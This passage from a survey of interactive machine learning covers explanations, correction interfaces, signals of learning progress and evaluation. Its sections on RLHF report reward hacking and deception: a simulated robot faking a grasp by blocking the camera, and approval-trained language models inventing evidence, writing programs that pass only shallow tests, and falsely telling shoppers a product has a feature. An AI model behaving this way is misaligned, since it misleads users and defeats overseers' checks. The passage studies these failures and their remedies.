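One remedy is to teach people how the learner works. Kulesza's group had human instructors do this for a music recommender, and found that the better people understood it, the better they could make it behave as they wanted. Few products come with an instructor, however, and a later study by the same group looked at explanations instead. People formed the most accurate mental models from the most complete explanations, and they distrusted the most simplified ones. They also said they would pay attention to an explanation only if it helped them control the predictions.

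### Explanatory debugging

EluciDebug combines these lessons in what Kulesza and colleagues call explanatory debugging, in which the program explains each prediction and the teacher makes corrections by changing the explanation. One panel shows the words that influenced the selected message, with larger type for stronger evidence, next to a chart of how many messages each folder contains. Another panel lists all the words the classifier uses, and people can add words, remove them, or drag their bars. To avoid overwhelming people, the program starts with the ten most informative words. It also rescales each correction as new labels arrive, so that the growing counts don't gradually outweigh it.

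Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with five hockey messages and five baseball messages, and 1,185 more were available to label. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that accepted only labels.

| | Explanations and word corrections | Labels only |
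|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) of the classifier at the end | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action, in percentage points | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy (F1) if the classifier had used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the classifier people actually used, correcting reasons was twice as efficient as labelling. But the label-only group's classifier was limited to ten words, while people with the full program ended up with about 36 on average. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the messages each person had labelled, the label-only group did better, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. For the same number of actions, though, it never did better than the other group. Correcting reasons is therefore most valuable when examples are scarce or slow to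 label. A designer who offers it should also keep encouraging people to label, since three people with the full program labelled nothing.

The 52% gain in understanding is harder to interpret. It came mostly from questions about words that have no obvious link to a topic but happened to occur in the training messages. On these questions, people who had used the full program scored 6.8 out of 8, and the others scored 2.8. However, only the full-program group received a list of the classifier's important words with the questionnaire, so the test partly measured whether people could read the list. Neither group understood much about the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although the full program displayed it with every prediction.

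People found the full program more helpful, and Kulesza and colleagues detected no difference in workload. But the full program gave users both explanations and a new way to make corrections, so the experiment can't show which of the two improved the classifier.

### Explanations without control

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanation and correction independently in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's email with a classifier that was about 76% accurate. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, one third couldn't correct anything, one third corrected or confirmed the classifier's choice of folder, and one third named three words the classifier should use. They told participants that corrections would take effect after all 20 messages, so nobody saw the classifier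 change.

Explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use the classifier. Being able to make corrections had the opposite effect. Explanations without corrections were therefore the worst combination, but there was no sign that explanations did less harm when people could make corrections. The least frustrating design let people correct the classifier and showed them no explanations. People's comments suggest that they were annoyed mainly by the poor quality of the explanations. One wrote, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases".

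People may be right to lose trust in a classifier that gets a quarter of its predictions wrong. Smith-Renner and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 180 people and a classifier that was about 94% accurate, and explanations no longer increased frustration. People who had to name words without seeing the classifier's reasons trusted it less than people who neither saw reasons nor made corrections. It may seem odd to be asked for detailed advice without any sign of what would help.

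The researchers also applied everyone's corrections afterwards. For the weaker classifier, named words raised accuracy to 86.2% and labels to 83.6%. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that EluciDebug's efficiency came more from letting people name words than from showing them the classifier's reasons. However, EluciDebug's users could watch each correction take effect and choose the next one accordingly, which may be when explanations are most useful.

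### Teachers who know less than they need to

Explanations can also persuade a teacher to accept a model's mistake. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 people judge from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The classifier selected the records it was least certain about and retrained after every answer. One group saw only the record, another also saw the classifier's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most. Each person labelled 20 records for a new classifier and 20 for one already trained on 200 answers.

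The classifiers improved about equally in all three groups, but the effect of explanations on people depended on how well they had done in a practice round. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the reasons as well led those who had done well to label more accurately. Those who had done badly labelled less accurately and accepted more wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer pulls a person's own judgement towards it. These results (p = 0.03 for accuracy and p = 0.05 for agreement with wrong predictions) need repeating, because each group had only 12 people and there were many possible interactions to test.

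Explanations also added work, but only for people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they examined the explanations closely. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking were less satisfied when they saw explanations.

In the same experiment, explanations helped people match their trust to the classifier's progress, which matters for deciding when to stop teaching. With explanations, trust rose from 2.42 out of 5 for the new classifier to 2.99 for the mature one. Trust didn't follow the classifier's progress in this way in the other groups. The new classifier's reasons were often visibly silly, which showed people that they shouldn't rely on it.

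This makes it hard to decide when to show reasons. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, point out that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad, and suggest showing them only after some rounds of training. That would protect a teacher who might believe a bad reason, but a teacher who could recognise one would lose a useful warning. Asking for her label before showing anything, as with bare predictions, would let her see the warning without anchoring her label.

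Ghai and colleagues also invited comments on the explanations. Most often, in 81 comments, people asked for a change in how much a feature counted, as in "Too much weight put into being married". Some repeated the same request record after record. The classifier learned only from labels, so these requests had no effect, and part of the dissatisfaction may have come from seeing faults they could not fix. People usually mentioned a single feature, so an interface that lets them adjust one bar at a time would suit them better than one that makes them rank every feature.

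### Whether making corrections lowers trust

Letting people correct a program may reduce their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) drew boxes around human faces in 90 photographs, with mistakes in 18, and showed them to 153 people as the work of a program. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong. Some people also had to redraw the wrong boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from this.

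People who redrew boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have to correct them. But the people who redrew boxes, unlike the others, also believed that the program was learning, so either the redrawing or this belief could have lowered their trust.

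In their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these possibilities using data from 107 people, some of it from the original study. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. Redrawing boxes made people rate the program's change over time more negatively, but it did not significantly lower their trust, and its effect on their estimates of accuracy fell just short of significance. The abstract's claim that trust and estimated accuracy were both lower is stronger than these tests support.

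Two further experiments in the same paper are closer to explanatory debugging. A naive Bayes classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and showed the five words that had counted most. The researchers reversed the meaning of three words, including "hardware", to create faults for people to find. Some people corrected nothing, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also edited the word list. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between these three groups in either experiment, the first with 144 online workers and the second with 94 students.

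Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the best five words are partly a matter of opinion, so editing them feels more like shaping the program than fixing its mistakes. They acknowledge that the difference could instead arise because the text classifier gave reasons and the face detector didn't. Smith-Renner and colleagues' weaker classifier even gained trust when people could correct it. The evidence that corrections reduce trust therefore comes mainly from one task, in which people corrected obvious mistakes and saw no reasons for them.

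### How a corrected reason enters training

In naive Bayes, the teacher can change the count behind a word. A neural network has no single number for a word such as "Dave" that she could safely lower, so she has to correct it through training. Teso and Kersting's method, explanatory interactive learning, adds two steps to active learning. The learner chooses an example, predicts its label and explains the prediction. The teacher corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts of the explanation that should not have counted.

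The program turns each mark into one or more counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label but with the marked part changed. Suppose every hockey message so far has contained both "Dave" and "rink", and the learner relies on "Dave". The teacher marks the name as irrelevant, and the program adds copies of the message without it, still labelled hockey. A classifier that relies only on "Dave" gets these copies wrong, while one that relies on "rink" gets them right. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applies the same strategy to deep networks. The strategy works with any learner that the program can retrain, because it changes only the data.

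The alternative is to change the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. A common form is

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ Aᵢ · (∂ŷ/∂xᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 if the teacher has marked feature i as irrelevant to this example and 0 otherwise. The derivative ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ measures how strongly the learner's output ŷ responds to a small change in that feature, and λ sets how much her correction matters compared with getting the label right. Suppose one classifier gives "Dave" a weight of 2 and "rink" a weight of 0, another has these weights reversed, and both fit the original messages equally well. If λ is 0.5 and the output is the sum of the weights, the penalty for each message in which she marked "Dave" as irrelevant is 0.5 × 2² = 2 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, so training favours the second. This method requires no extra data, but the program needs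 access to the learner's derivatives.

Both methods let the teacher rule out a feature such as marriage, but she can't use either to say that it should count somewhat less. People made that kind of request most often in Ghai and colleagues' study.

The teacher can also correct only what she sees. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes the examples, predictions and explanations she is shown as a "narrative" that builds up over the lesson. But an active learner usually asks about examples it is unsure of. If it confidently files all of Dave's messages under hockey, it may never ask about one, and she won't see its bad reason for doing so. She needs to be able to pick some examples herself and ask for the reasons behind the learner's predictions.

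Teachers can also label inconsistently. *Talking Back* (2025) starts from a system that challenges the teacher when a new label seems to conflict with an earlier one, and proposes letting her answer with a reason. For example, she could reply that one message belongs under hockey and a similar one under baseball because only the first mentions a rink. Storing this as two separate explanations would lose the similarity between the messages, which is what makes "rink" the deciding word. The proposal covers only the interface, and a learning algorithm would still need a way to use such comparisons.

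### Whether the reasons shown are the real ones

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the learner based its prediction on the features shown. If it didn't, the teacher will correct a reason that the learner never used. Faithful explanations are easy to produce with naive Bayes or the logistic regression that Ghai and colleagues used, because the program can take the explanation from the same numbers that produce the prediction.

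Even then, the designer has to choose what to leave out. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted the three words whose probabilities differed most between the two topics, regardless of which topic each word supported. A message classified as hockey could therefore have a highlighted word that had counted towards baseball. They acknowledge that this happened more with the weaker classifier and may have added to people's frustration. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish unsound explanations from incomplete ones. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound because it describes a different model. Showing only 10 of 10,000 features is incomplete, but what it shows can still be true.

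Large neural networks make both problems worse. One common solution is to fit a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour and show the teacher the simple model's weights. The teacher then sees an approximation, and changing it doesn't change the network. Retraining the network on counterexamples does change it, but if the approximation was wrong, this will train the network to ignore something it wasn't using.

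A language model can give its reasons in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a bar chart but also easier to mistake for a record of how it reached the answer. These sentences are further output from the model, and they can be plausible without matching the process that produced the answer. A teacher who corrects them may improve the model's later explanations without changing its decisions. The experiments with EluciDebug, the census records and the sports emails all used small classifiers with readable weights, as did Honeycutt and colleagues' text experiments in 2026. These experiments therefore can't show whether people teach a language model better when it explains itself.

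A designer can check faithfulness without looking inside the model by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the prediction changes. In the email example, deleting "Dave" from the message about the pitcher lowers the probability of hockey from 73% to 25%, so the name was the reason. If a language model attributes a rejected job application to lack of experience, the designer can submit the same application with ten more years of experience. One unchanged decision proves little, since the application may have had other faults. But if the decision stays the same across many such pairs, the stated reason isn't the real one, and the interface shouldn't invite anyone to correct that reason.

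## Keeping displayed progress true to real learning

Signs of progress can mislead a teacher just as unfaithful explanations can. A robot may nod after a correction and make the same mistake an hour later, or a chatbot may apologise for an error and repeat it in the next conversation. Designers can prevent some of these false signals by showing the teacher when the model changes and what effect the change had. The problem is harder when the learner's reward depends on the teacher's impression, because training can then improve that impression instead of the skill.

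### When the model changes and when the teacher thinks it does

People who correct a child expect it to have some effect straight away. A robot may store a correction and learn from it overnight, or never. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching systems by coupling, its term for how closely model updates follow the teaching.

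| Coupling | When the model changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A warehouse robot in a baseline trial ignores a worker's corrections |
| Singular | Once, after all the teaching | A robot watches a full set of demonstrations, then builds a new model |
| Iterative | Several times, at breaks in the task | A robot pauses to learn after each hallway |
| Step | Continuously | A robot learns at every moment of the interaction |

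A robot could also combine immediate and delayed learning, for example by adjusting its grip right away but updating its map of the building only at the end of the day.

Dallas and colleagues place each system on this scale twice, first by when the model changes and what triggers the change, and then by when the first visible sign of a change appears, because that is when a teacher could first conclude that the robot has learned something. The two placements can differ in either direction. Sophie, the simulated cook, learned from a punishment immediately but showed it only later. A robot with a scripted nod seems to learn at once, even though it may not have learned anything.

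Dallas and colleagues kept 20 of the 195 references in Baraka and colleagues' review, all describing work in which a person taught a robot and influenced its behaviour. None of the robots had pure step coupling. Three systems learned continuously from their own actions and added the teacher's input at particular moments, while the robot that came closest to looking like a continuous learner was not learning.

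When all the teaching came before any learning, people tended to give demonstrations that repeated one another. One exception was an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. It still learned only afterwards, but people who saw it move cared more about variety and gave more varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still. Dallas and colleagues think the movement made the robot seem to be learning along the way. But the new starting positions could also have prompted people to vary their demonstrations, even if nobody thought the robot had learned.

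The review is preliminary. Its papers come from a single reference list, and it doesn't combine their results statistically. Dallas and colleagues also inferred what teachers perceived from how each system conveyed its updates, without asking the teachers. The scale is therefore useful for describing a mismatch in timing, but the review can't show how often teachers get the timing wrong or what problems this causes them.

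Displaying progress before the machine has learned could lead a teacher to repeat corrections unnecessarily. Suppose a robot says "Got it" after every correction but retrains only at night. Its teacher sees the same mistake ten minutes later, assumes the correction failed, and repeats it four times. The training data now contains five copies of a correction she may have meant as a minor point. If the robot had said "I'll learn that tonight", she would probably have corrected it once.

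Dallas and colleagues describe a trade-off in systems that expose several learning processes, which are easier for the teacher to understand but require more effort from her. A message about when to check whether the robot has learned avoids most of this trade-off, because she can use it without knowing how the robot learns.

### Whether an update helped

A teacher who knows when the model changes can still be wrong about what it learned. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to show teachers this mismatch directly. In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. One group saw no score, another saw a score for the robot's performance, and the third saw a score for how well the robot's learning matched what the teacher had intended. A language model worked out that intention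 from the teacher's description.

The people who saw the mismatch score taught the robot best, but they showed no better explicit understanding of how it learned. The score seems to have guided their teaching without correcting their ideas about how the robot learned, so they might do no better with the next robot if it had no such score. A separate "supervisor" program calculated the score, so the robot had no direct control over it. But the supervisor must be able to find out what the robot has learned, which is much easier in a small puzzle than in a kitchen.

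In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a simpler judgement, whether a teacher can tell that her own feedback has made an agent worse. They analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent on a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent play and marked moves they would have made differently. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with all their corrections so far.

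This doesn't always help. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates raised the score on the board where people had given their corrections, but only 65% raised the average score across 18 boards.

That group saw only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most, a display Solomon and colleagues call salient contrast. The researchers had warned people that an update could make the agent worse.

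| | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates judged correctly for the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates judged correctly for all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board again were worse than chance at rejecting harmful updates, because they saw only the board most likely to have improved. An update can improve play on one board and damage it on most others. The display did show how their feedback had changed the agent, and they rated it higher for showing this. People shown the salient contrast ended up with better agents than those who saw a random board or only the notice.

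The exact p-values deserve little weight. The main test statistic is larger than a comparison of 73 people with 62 could produce, so the tests must count each choice separately, although the same person made several of them. The gap of 30 percentage points is large enough that the finding probably still holds.

A more serious obstacle to using the display is that the program needed the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference in score. Solomon and colleagues had set that rule themselves, but with a real teacher, the agent has to learn it. A designer could instead look for the situation where the two policies act most differently and let the teacher judge which is better.

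An extreme case can also mislead the teacher. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the last. It gains 0.67 points on average, but the display would show the one board where it does badly, so she would probably reject it. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the corrected board with a contrasting one. Adding a few ordinary boards would show her how typical the contrast is.

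### A robot that reacted without learning

The learner's policy did change in these experiments, but the robot in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) only looked like a continuous learner. The researchers recruited 59 people with almost no experience of robots to show eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid, and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. They told participants that the robot would try to replicate the movements. It did so by replaying recorded positions, which revealed nothing about learning because the robot had no learning algorithm in the experiment.

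After each demonstration, the robot either copied the object's whole path or moved the object in a straight line to its final position. A straight line works for hanging up a phone, where only the end position matters, but it works poorly for cleaning a window. People could repeat a demonstration as often as they liked, but the robot always responded to a given action in the same way, so better teaching could not improve its window cleaning.

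People gave an average of 2.64 demonstrations when the robot went straight to the end position and 1.56 when it copied the path. For actions like cleaning a window, the average rose to 2.99 when the robot went straight to the end position. Vollmer and colleagues found in an earlier analysis that people simplified their second demonstration after a wrong reply and emphasised the important parts after a partly correct one. These are sensible ways to teach, but the effort was wasted.

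The robot's gaze also affected people, even during their first demonstration of each action, before it had replied:

| Where the robot looked | Length of demonstration | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| At the moving object, or ahead to where it would go | 9.0 seconds | 0.24 m/s |
| At random between relevant places | 8.9 seconds | 0.28 m/s |
| At one fixed point | 6.7 seconds | 0.32 m/s |

People gave significantly slower and longer demonstrations when the robot's gaze was attentive than when it was fixed. But their demonstrations didn't differ significantly between the attentive gaze and the random one, whose timing Vollmer and colleagues had modelled on children between one and two years old. They suggest that even random gaze opens "a channel of communication". So people slowed down for a robot that moved its head, but there is no good evidence that they were responding to what it seemed to understand.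 The studies of Sophie's glances had no random-gaze control.

Vollmer and colleagues point out that slower demonstrations might help a robot that does learn. A designer could therefore use the robot's gaze to improve the data, even though the gaze conveys nothing about learning. But the teacher may mistake attention for progress and overestimate the robot, or keep repeating a lesson that has no effect.

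One way to avoid this is to use gaze only to show that the robot is watching, and a different signal to show learning. The code that changes the model should trigger the learning signal, so that it can't appear when nothing has changed. That signal would still show only that an update happened, so the teacher needs to compare old and new behaviour to see whether the update helped.

Designers can also explain to teachers what kind of machine they are teaching. *Why robots should be technical* argues that imitating human behaviour may make a robot more pleasant but harder to predict. In its online study, explaining technical concepts improved people's mental models of the robot.

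### Whether a chatbot keeps a correction

When a user corrects a chatbot and it replies "You're right, I'll remember that," it generates those words the same way as any other text. The language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation. The correction can affect the next answer because it is part of the model's input. When the conversation ends, or grows so long that the program drops the part containing the correction, the correction is lost unless the program has saved a note of it. Developers may later train a model on the conversation, but the user can't see whether they did.

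An interface could label each correction, for example as "used in this chat" or "saved for later chats". A user can also test whether a correction was saved by starting a new conversation and setting a similar problem. She should compare the answer with one from a chatbot that never received the correction, since the first mistake may have been due to chance.

Even within one conversation, a better second answer doesn't prove that the correction helped. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement came from just trying again. They gave 13 language models problems with checkable answers. Each model had up to ten attempts, and after each wrong one, a model acting as teacher commented on the mistake without giving away the answer. In one control, the learner kept trying without comments, and in another, it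 commented on its own work.

| Extra problems solved after the first attempt, in percentage points | Trying again | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Just trying again produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that learners made with the best teacher. The true share may be a little higher, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each learner after seeing the results. Good feedback clearly helped, but someone who explains a mistake and then gets a correct answer might have got it just by asking the learner to try again.

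The experiments also separate the ability to use feedback from the ability to solve problems at once. Cupiał and colleagues calculate

normalised gain = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

This is the share of initially unsolved problems that the learner eventually solves. A model that goes from 40% to 70% solves half of them, while one that goes from 70% to 79% solves only 30%, although it finishes higher. In the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the much smaller Gemma4-31B on three of the four kinds of problem, but Gemma usually gained more and finished ahead.

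Differences between learners explained at least 77% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers at most 12%. These figures partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, because a very weak learner gains little from any teacher. Still, a high score on a standard test isn't enough to show someone choosing which chatbot to teach that it will use corrections well.

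In the main experiments, the learner could see only its latest attempt and the comment on it. Letting the Gemma models see five past exchanges instead of one raised their average accuracy across all turns by about 9 percentage points in mathematics and 12 in programming. The teacher models also saw the longer history, so their comments may have improved too. Each episode stopped once the learner solved the problem, so none of these results shows whether a correction carries over to the next problem.

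### Learning to look right

A chatbot's polite reply can mislead its user even if no one trained it to mislead. When a learner is rewarded for winning approval, training can make its behaviour more misleading over time.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train simulated robots and video-game agents. People watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour, such that

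P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If these are 2 and 1, the network expects people to prefer the first clip 73% of the time. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

If two clips look the same, people will choose each about half the time, and the formula will lead the network to give them equal rewards, whatever actually happened in them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to block the camera's view of the object with its gripper, which looked like a successful grasp. Nobody designed this trick, whereas Knox and colleagues had programmed their Tetris agents to act badly to draw feedback. Training reinforced whatever people approved of, and from that camera angle they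 couldn't tell the trick from a real grasp.

A little arithmetic shows why training might favour the trick. Let c be the share of the learner's attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that people approve, and f the share of wrong attempts that they approve by mistake. Then

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · f

Suppose half of a learner's attempts are right, and people approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 65%. The learner could raise it to 75% by getting 70% of its attempts right, or by making just as many mistakes and getting people to approve 60% of them. Training will tend towards whichever change is easier to find.

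As the mistakes become more convincing, the learner also gains less approval from being right. Each extra percentage point of correct attempts raises approval by a − f points, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.3 once people approve 60% of the mistakes.

The same applies to a display if it affects how the teacher rewards the learner. If she rewards a robot more when it looks attentive, and training controls where the robot looks, it will learn to look attentive. Sophie's glances were safer because a fixed rule produced them from Sophie's own values. Training couldn't change that rule, though it could change the values.

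Collecting comparisons throughout training catches some of these problems. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, one agent learned to play the video game Pong without losing points but also without scoring, which led to very long rallies. Someone who saw these rallies would have preferred a clip in which the agent scored. But more comparisons from the same camera angle would not have exposed the false grasp, because people were already watching it from that angle.

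### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval does this to language models. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the judges more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

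They tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from a model of people's judgements of arguments about similar passages.

| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
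| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. A few gullible judges can't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of all judges made more mistakes after the model was trained. The people judging programs even spent slightly longer on each one.

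After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more believable made-up evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on a few tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test its judge wrote.

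Another comparison suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for outputs that were really correct, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

The programming result is limited because the model learned to satisfy a simulation of a hurried judge. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched people's judgements better than true correctness did. The reading results come closer to how developers train chatbots. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes.

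### False claims after training for satisfaction

A year later, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a more direct effect. They examined small Llama models that had been through training for immediate user satisfaction and that advised shoppers. The assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, knew that it didn't, or had no information. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

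| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the assistant's knowledge supported 73% of its positive claims (87.5 out of 120.2) before training and only 39% afterwards. An assistant that always said yes would have reached 33%, so a positive answer had become almost useless to the shopper.

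Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it assigned to the answers when the question was multiple-choice. These estimates changed less than the model's claims did. The training seems to have weakened the link between the model's multiple-choice answers and its claims to the shopper more than it reduced the model's ability to identify the facts. This supports measuring a learner's state separately from its statements to its teacher, though a multiple-choice answer is also an output, not a direct measurement of belief.

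The evidence is strong that training models on approval can lead them to mislead people, but these experiments don't establish how often today's largest assistants do so. Liang and colleagues' models learned from a reward for immediate satisfaction, while commercial developers may combine approval with checks for accuracy.

### Signals that training doesn't reward

Computing a signal outside the learner, as Richter and colleagues did, stops the learner from displaying whatever number pleases the teacher. But using the signal as a reward can still encourage the wrong behaviour. Wen and colleagues also ran their two simple tests outside the learner, and the model learned to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. A signal is safer if it is computed outside the learner and not used to set the reward, including any reward a teacher gives after seeing the signal.

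The teacher needs to see some signs of progress to teach, so a designer can't keep every signal out of the reward. Holding some tests back is more practical. The teacher uses one display during lessons, and separate tests measure whether the learner is ready. Someone teaching a robot to set the table could keep one table and a few mugs out of every lesson and use them only for these tests.

Held-out tests must differ enough from what the learner practised on. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study wrote tests that were new to the model but resembled the simple ones it had learned to pass. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed the mistakes. A test also loses value if the designer keeps using it to choose between versions of the learner. Even if the learner never trains on the test, choosing the highest scorer each time will eventually favour a version that suits that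 particular test.

Automatic detectors cannot yet replace such tests. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect wrong output. The probe was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the team's own approval-trained model. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss mistakes that became convincing through ordinary training.

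Another remedy is to give the people who judge the learner better information. OpenAI fixed the false grasp by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth. This works well once somebody knows what the judges are missing. *RLHS* (2025) extends the idea to advice whose quality becomes clear only later. Judges see a simulation of what happened next before they rate the advice, so a shopper could learn that the phone lacks the feature she wanted. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these later ratings made the advice more useful than training on immediate ratings did, and people remained satisfied with it.

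However, the simulation must predict the consequences accurately, which is harder for medical or career advice than for a shopping list of features. If it leaves out a harm, the learner can earn approval for advice that causes that harm.

Better information also helps only if people have fairly stable opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect such opinions, because people answer without a real opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority judgement on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't study learners that mislead people, but a learner trained on such ratings could win approval through whatever swayed the rater that day. Asking people to rate some items twice, a few days apart, would show which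 of their judgements are stable enough to train on.

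## Testing whether an interface improves teaching

Held-out tests measure how well a learner has learned, but a designer needs a comparison to find out whether the interface helped. Before recruiting anyone, the designer should write down which teaching decision the display is meant to change and how large a gain would justify building it. Similar people then teach the same learner with and without the display, and the designer tests every trained learner on cases that nobody used in a lesson.

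According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), researchers tend to evaluate the algorithm or the interface in isolation. Neither evaluation is enough to test whether an interface improves teaching, because a display can improve the learner only by changing what the teacher does.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

Huang and colleagues' online study showed that signals can improve people's judgement of one learner and the performance of a different learner, so a designer should measure judgement and performance separately. Most of the measures below come from the catalogue in Habibian and colleagues' review.

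| Outcome | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's understanding | Her predictions of what the learner will do in new cases | An overall rating can hide errors that cancel out |
| The teacher's behaviour | Teaching time, number of inputs, effort per input, and the share that address a gap | More input may be wasted input |
| The learner's performance | Success on unseen cases, or regret | The learner may do well only on cases like those in the lessons |
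| Workload and trust | The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and which tasks she lets the learner do alone | Trust can rise when it shouldn't |

Suppose a teacher overestimates a robot's success with plates by 30 percentage points and underestimates its success with glasses by 30. Her average mental model discrepancy is zero, although she is wrong about both. Asking her to predict individual cases reveals both errors. The designer should usually hide the display before asking, or the test may only measure whether she can read it.

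Regret is the reward the best possible behaviour would earn minus the reward the learned behaviour earns. Habibian and colleagues point out that a robot can learn parameters close to the right ones and still do the task incorrectly. For example, a robot that places a cup two centimetres from the right spot may drop it off the shelf.

Questionnaires are easy to run, but agreement with a statement like "I could tell what the robot had learned" measures only the teacher's impression. The people who misread the PR2's gaze would have agreed with that statement. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give this warning in their title, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Asking about each topic twice, once positively and once negatively, helps reveal inconsistent answers. When Habibian and colleagues did this in their chair-assembly study, the two answers about adapting to the robot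 didn't agree well enough to count as one measure, so they left that topic out of their further tests.

### Choosing a fair comparison

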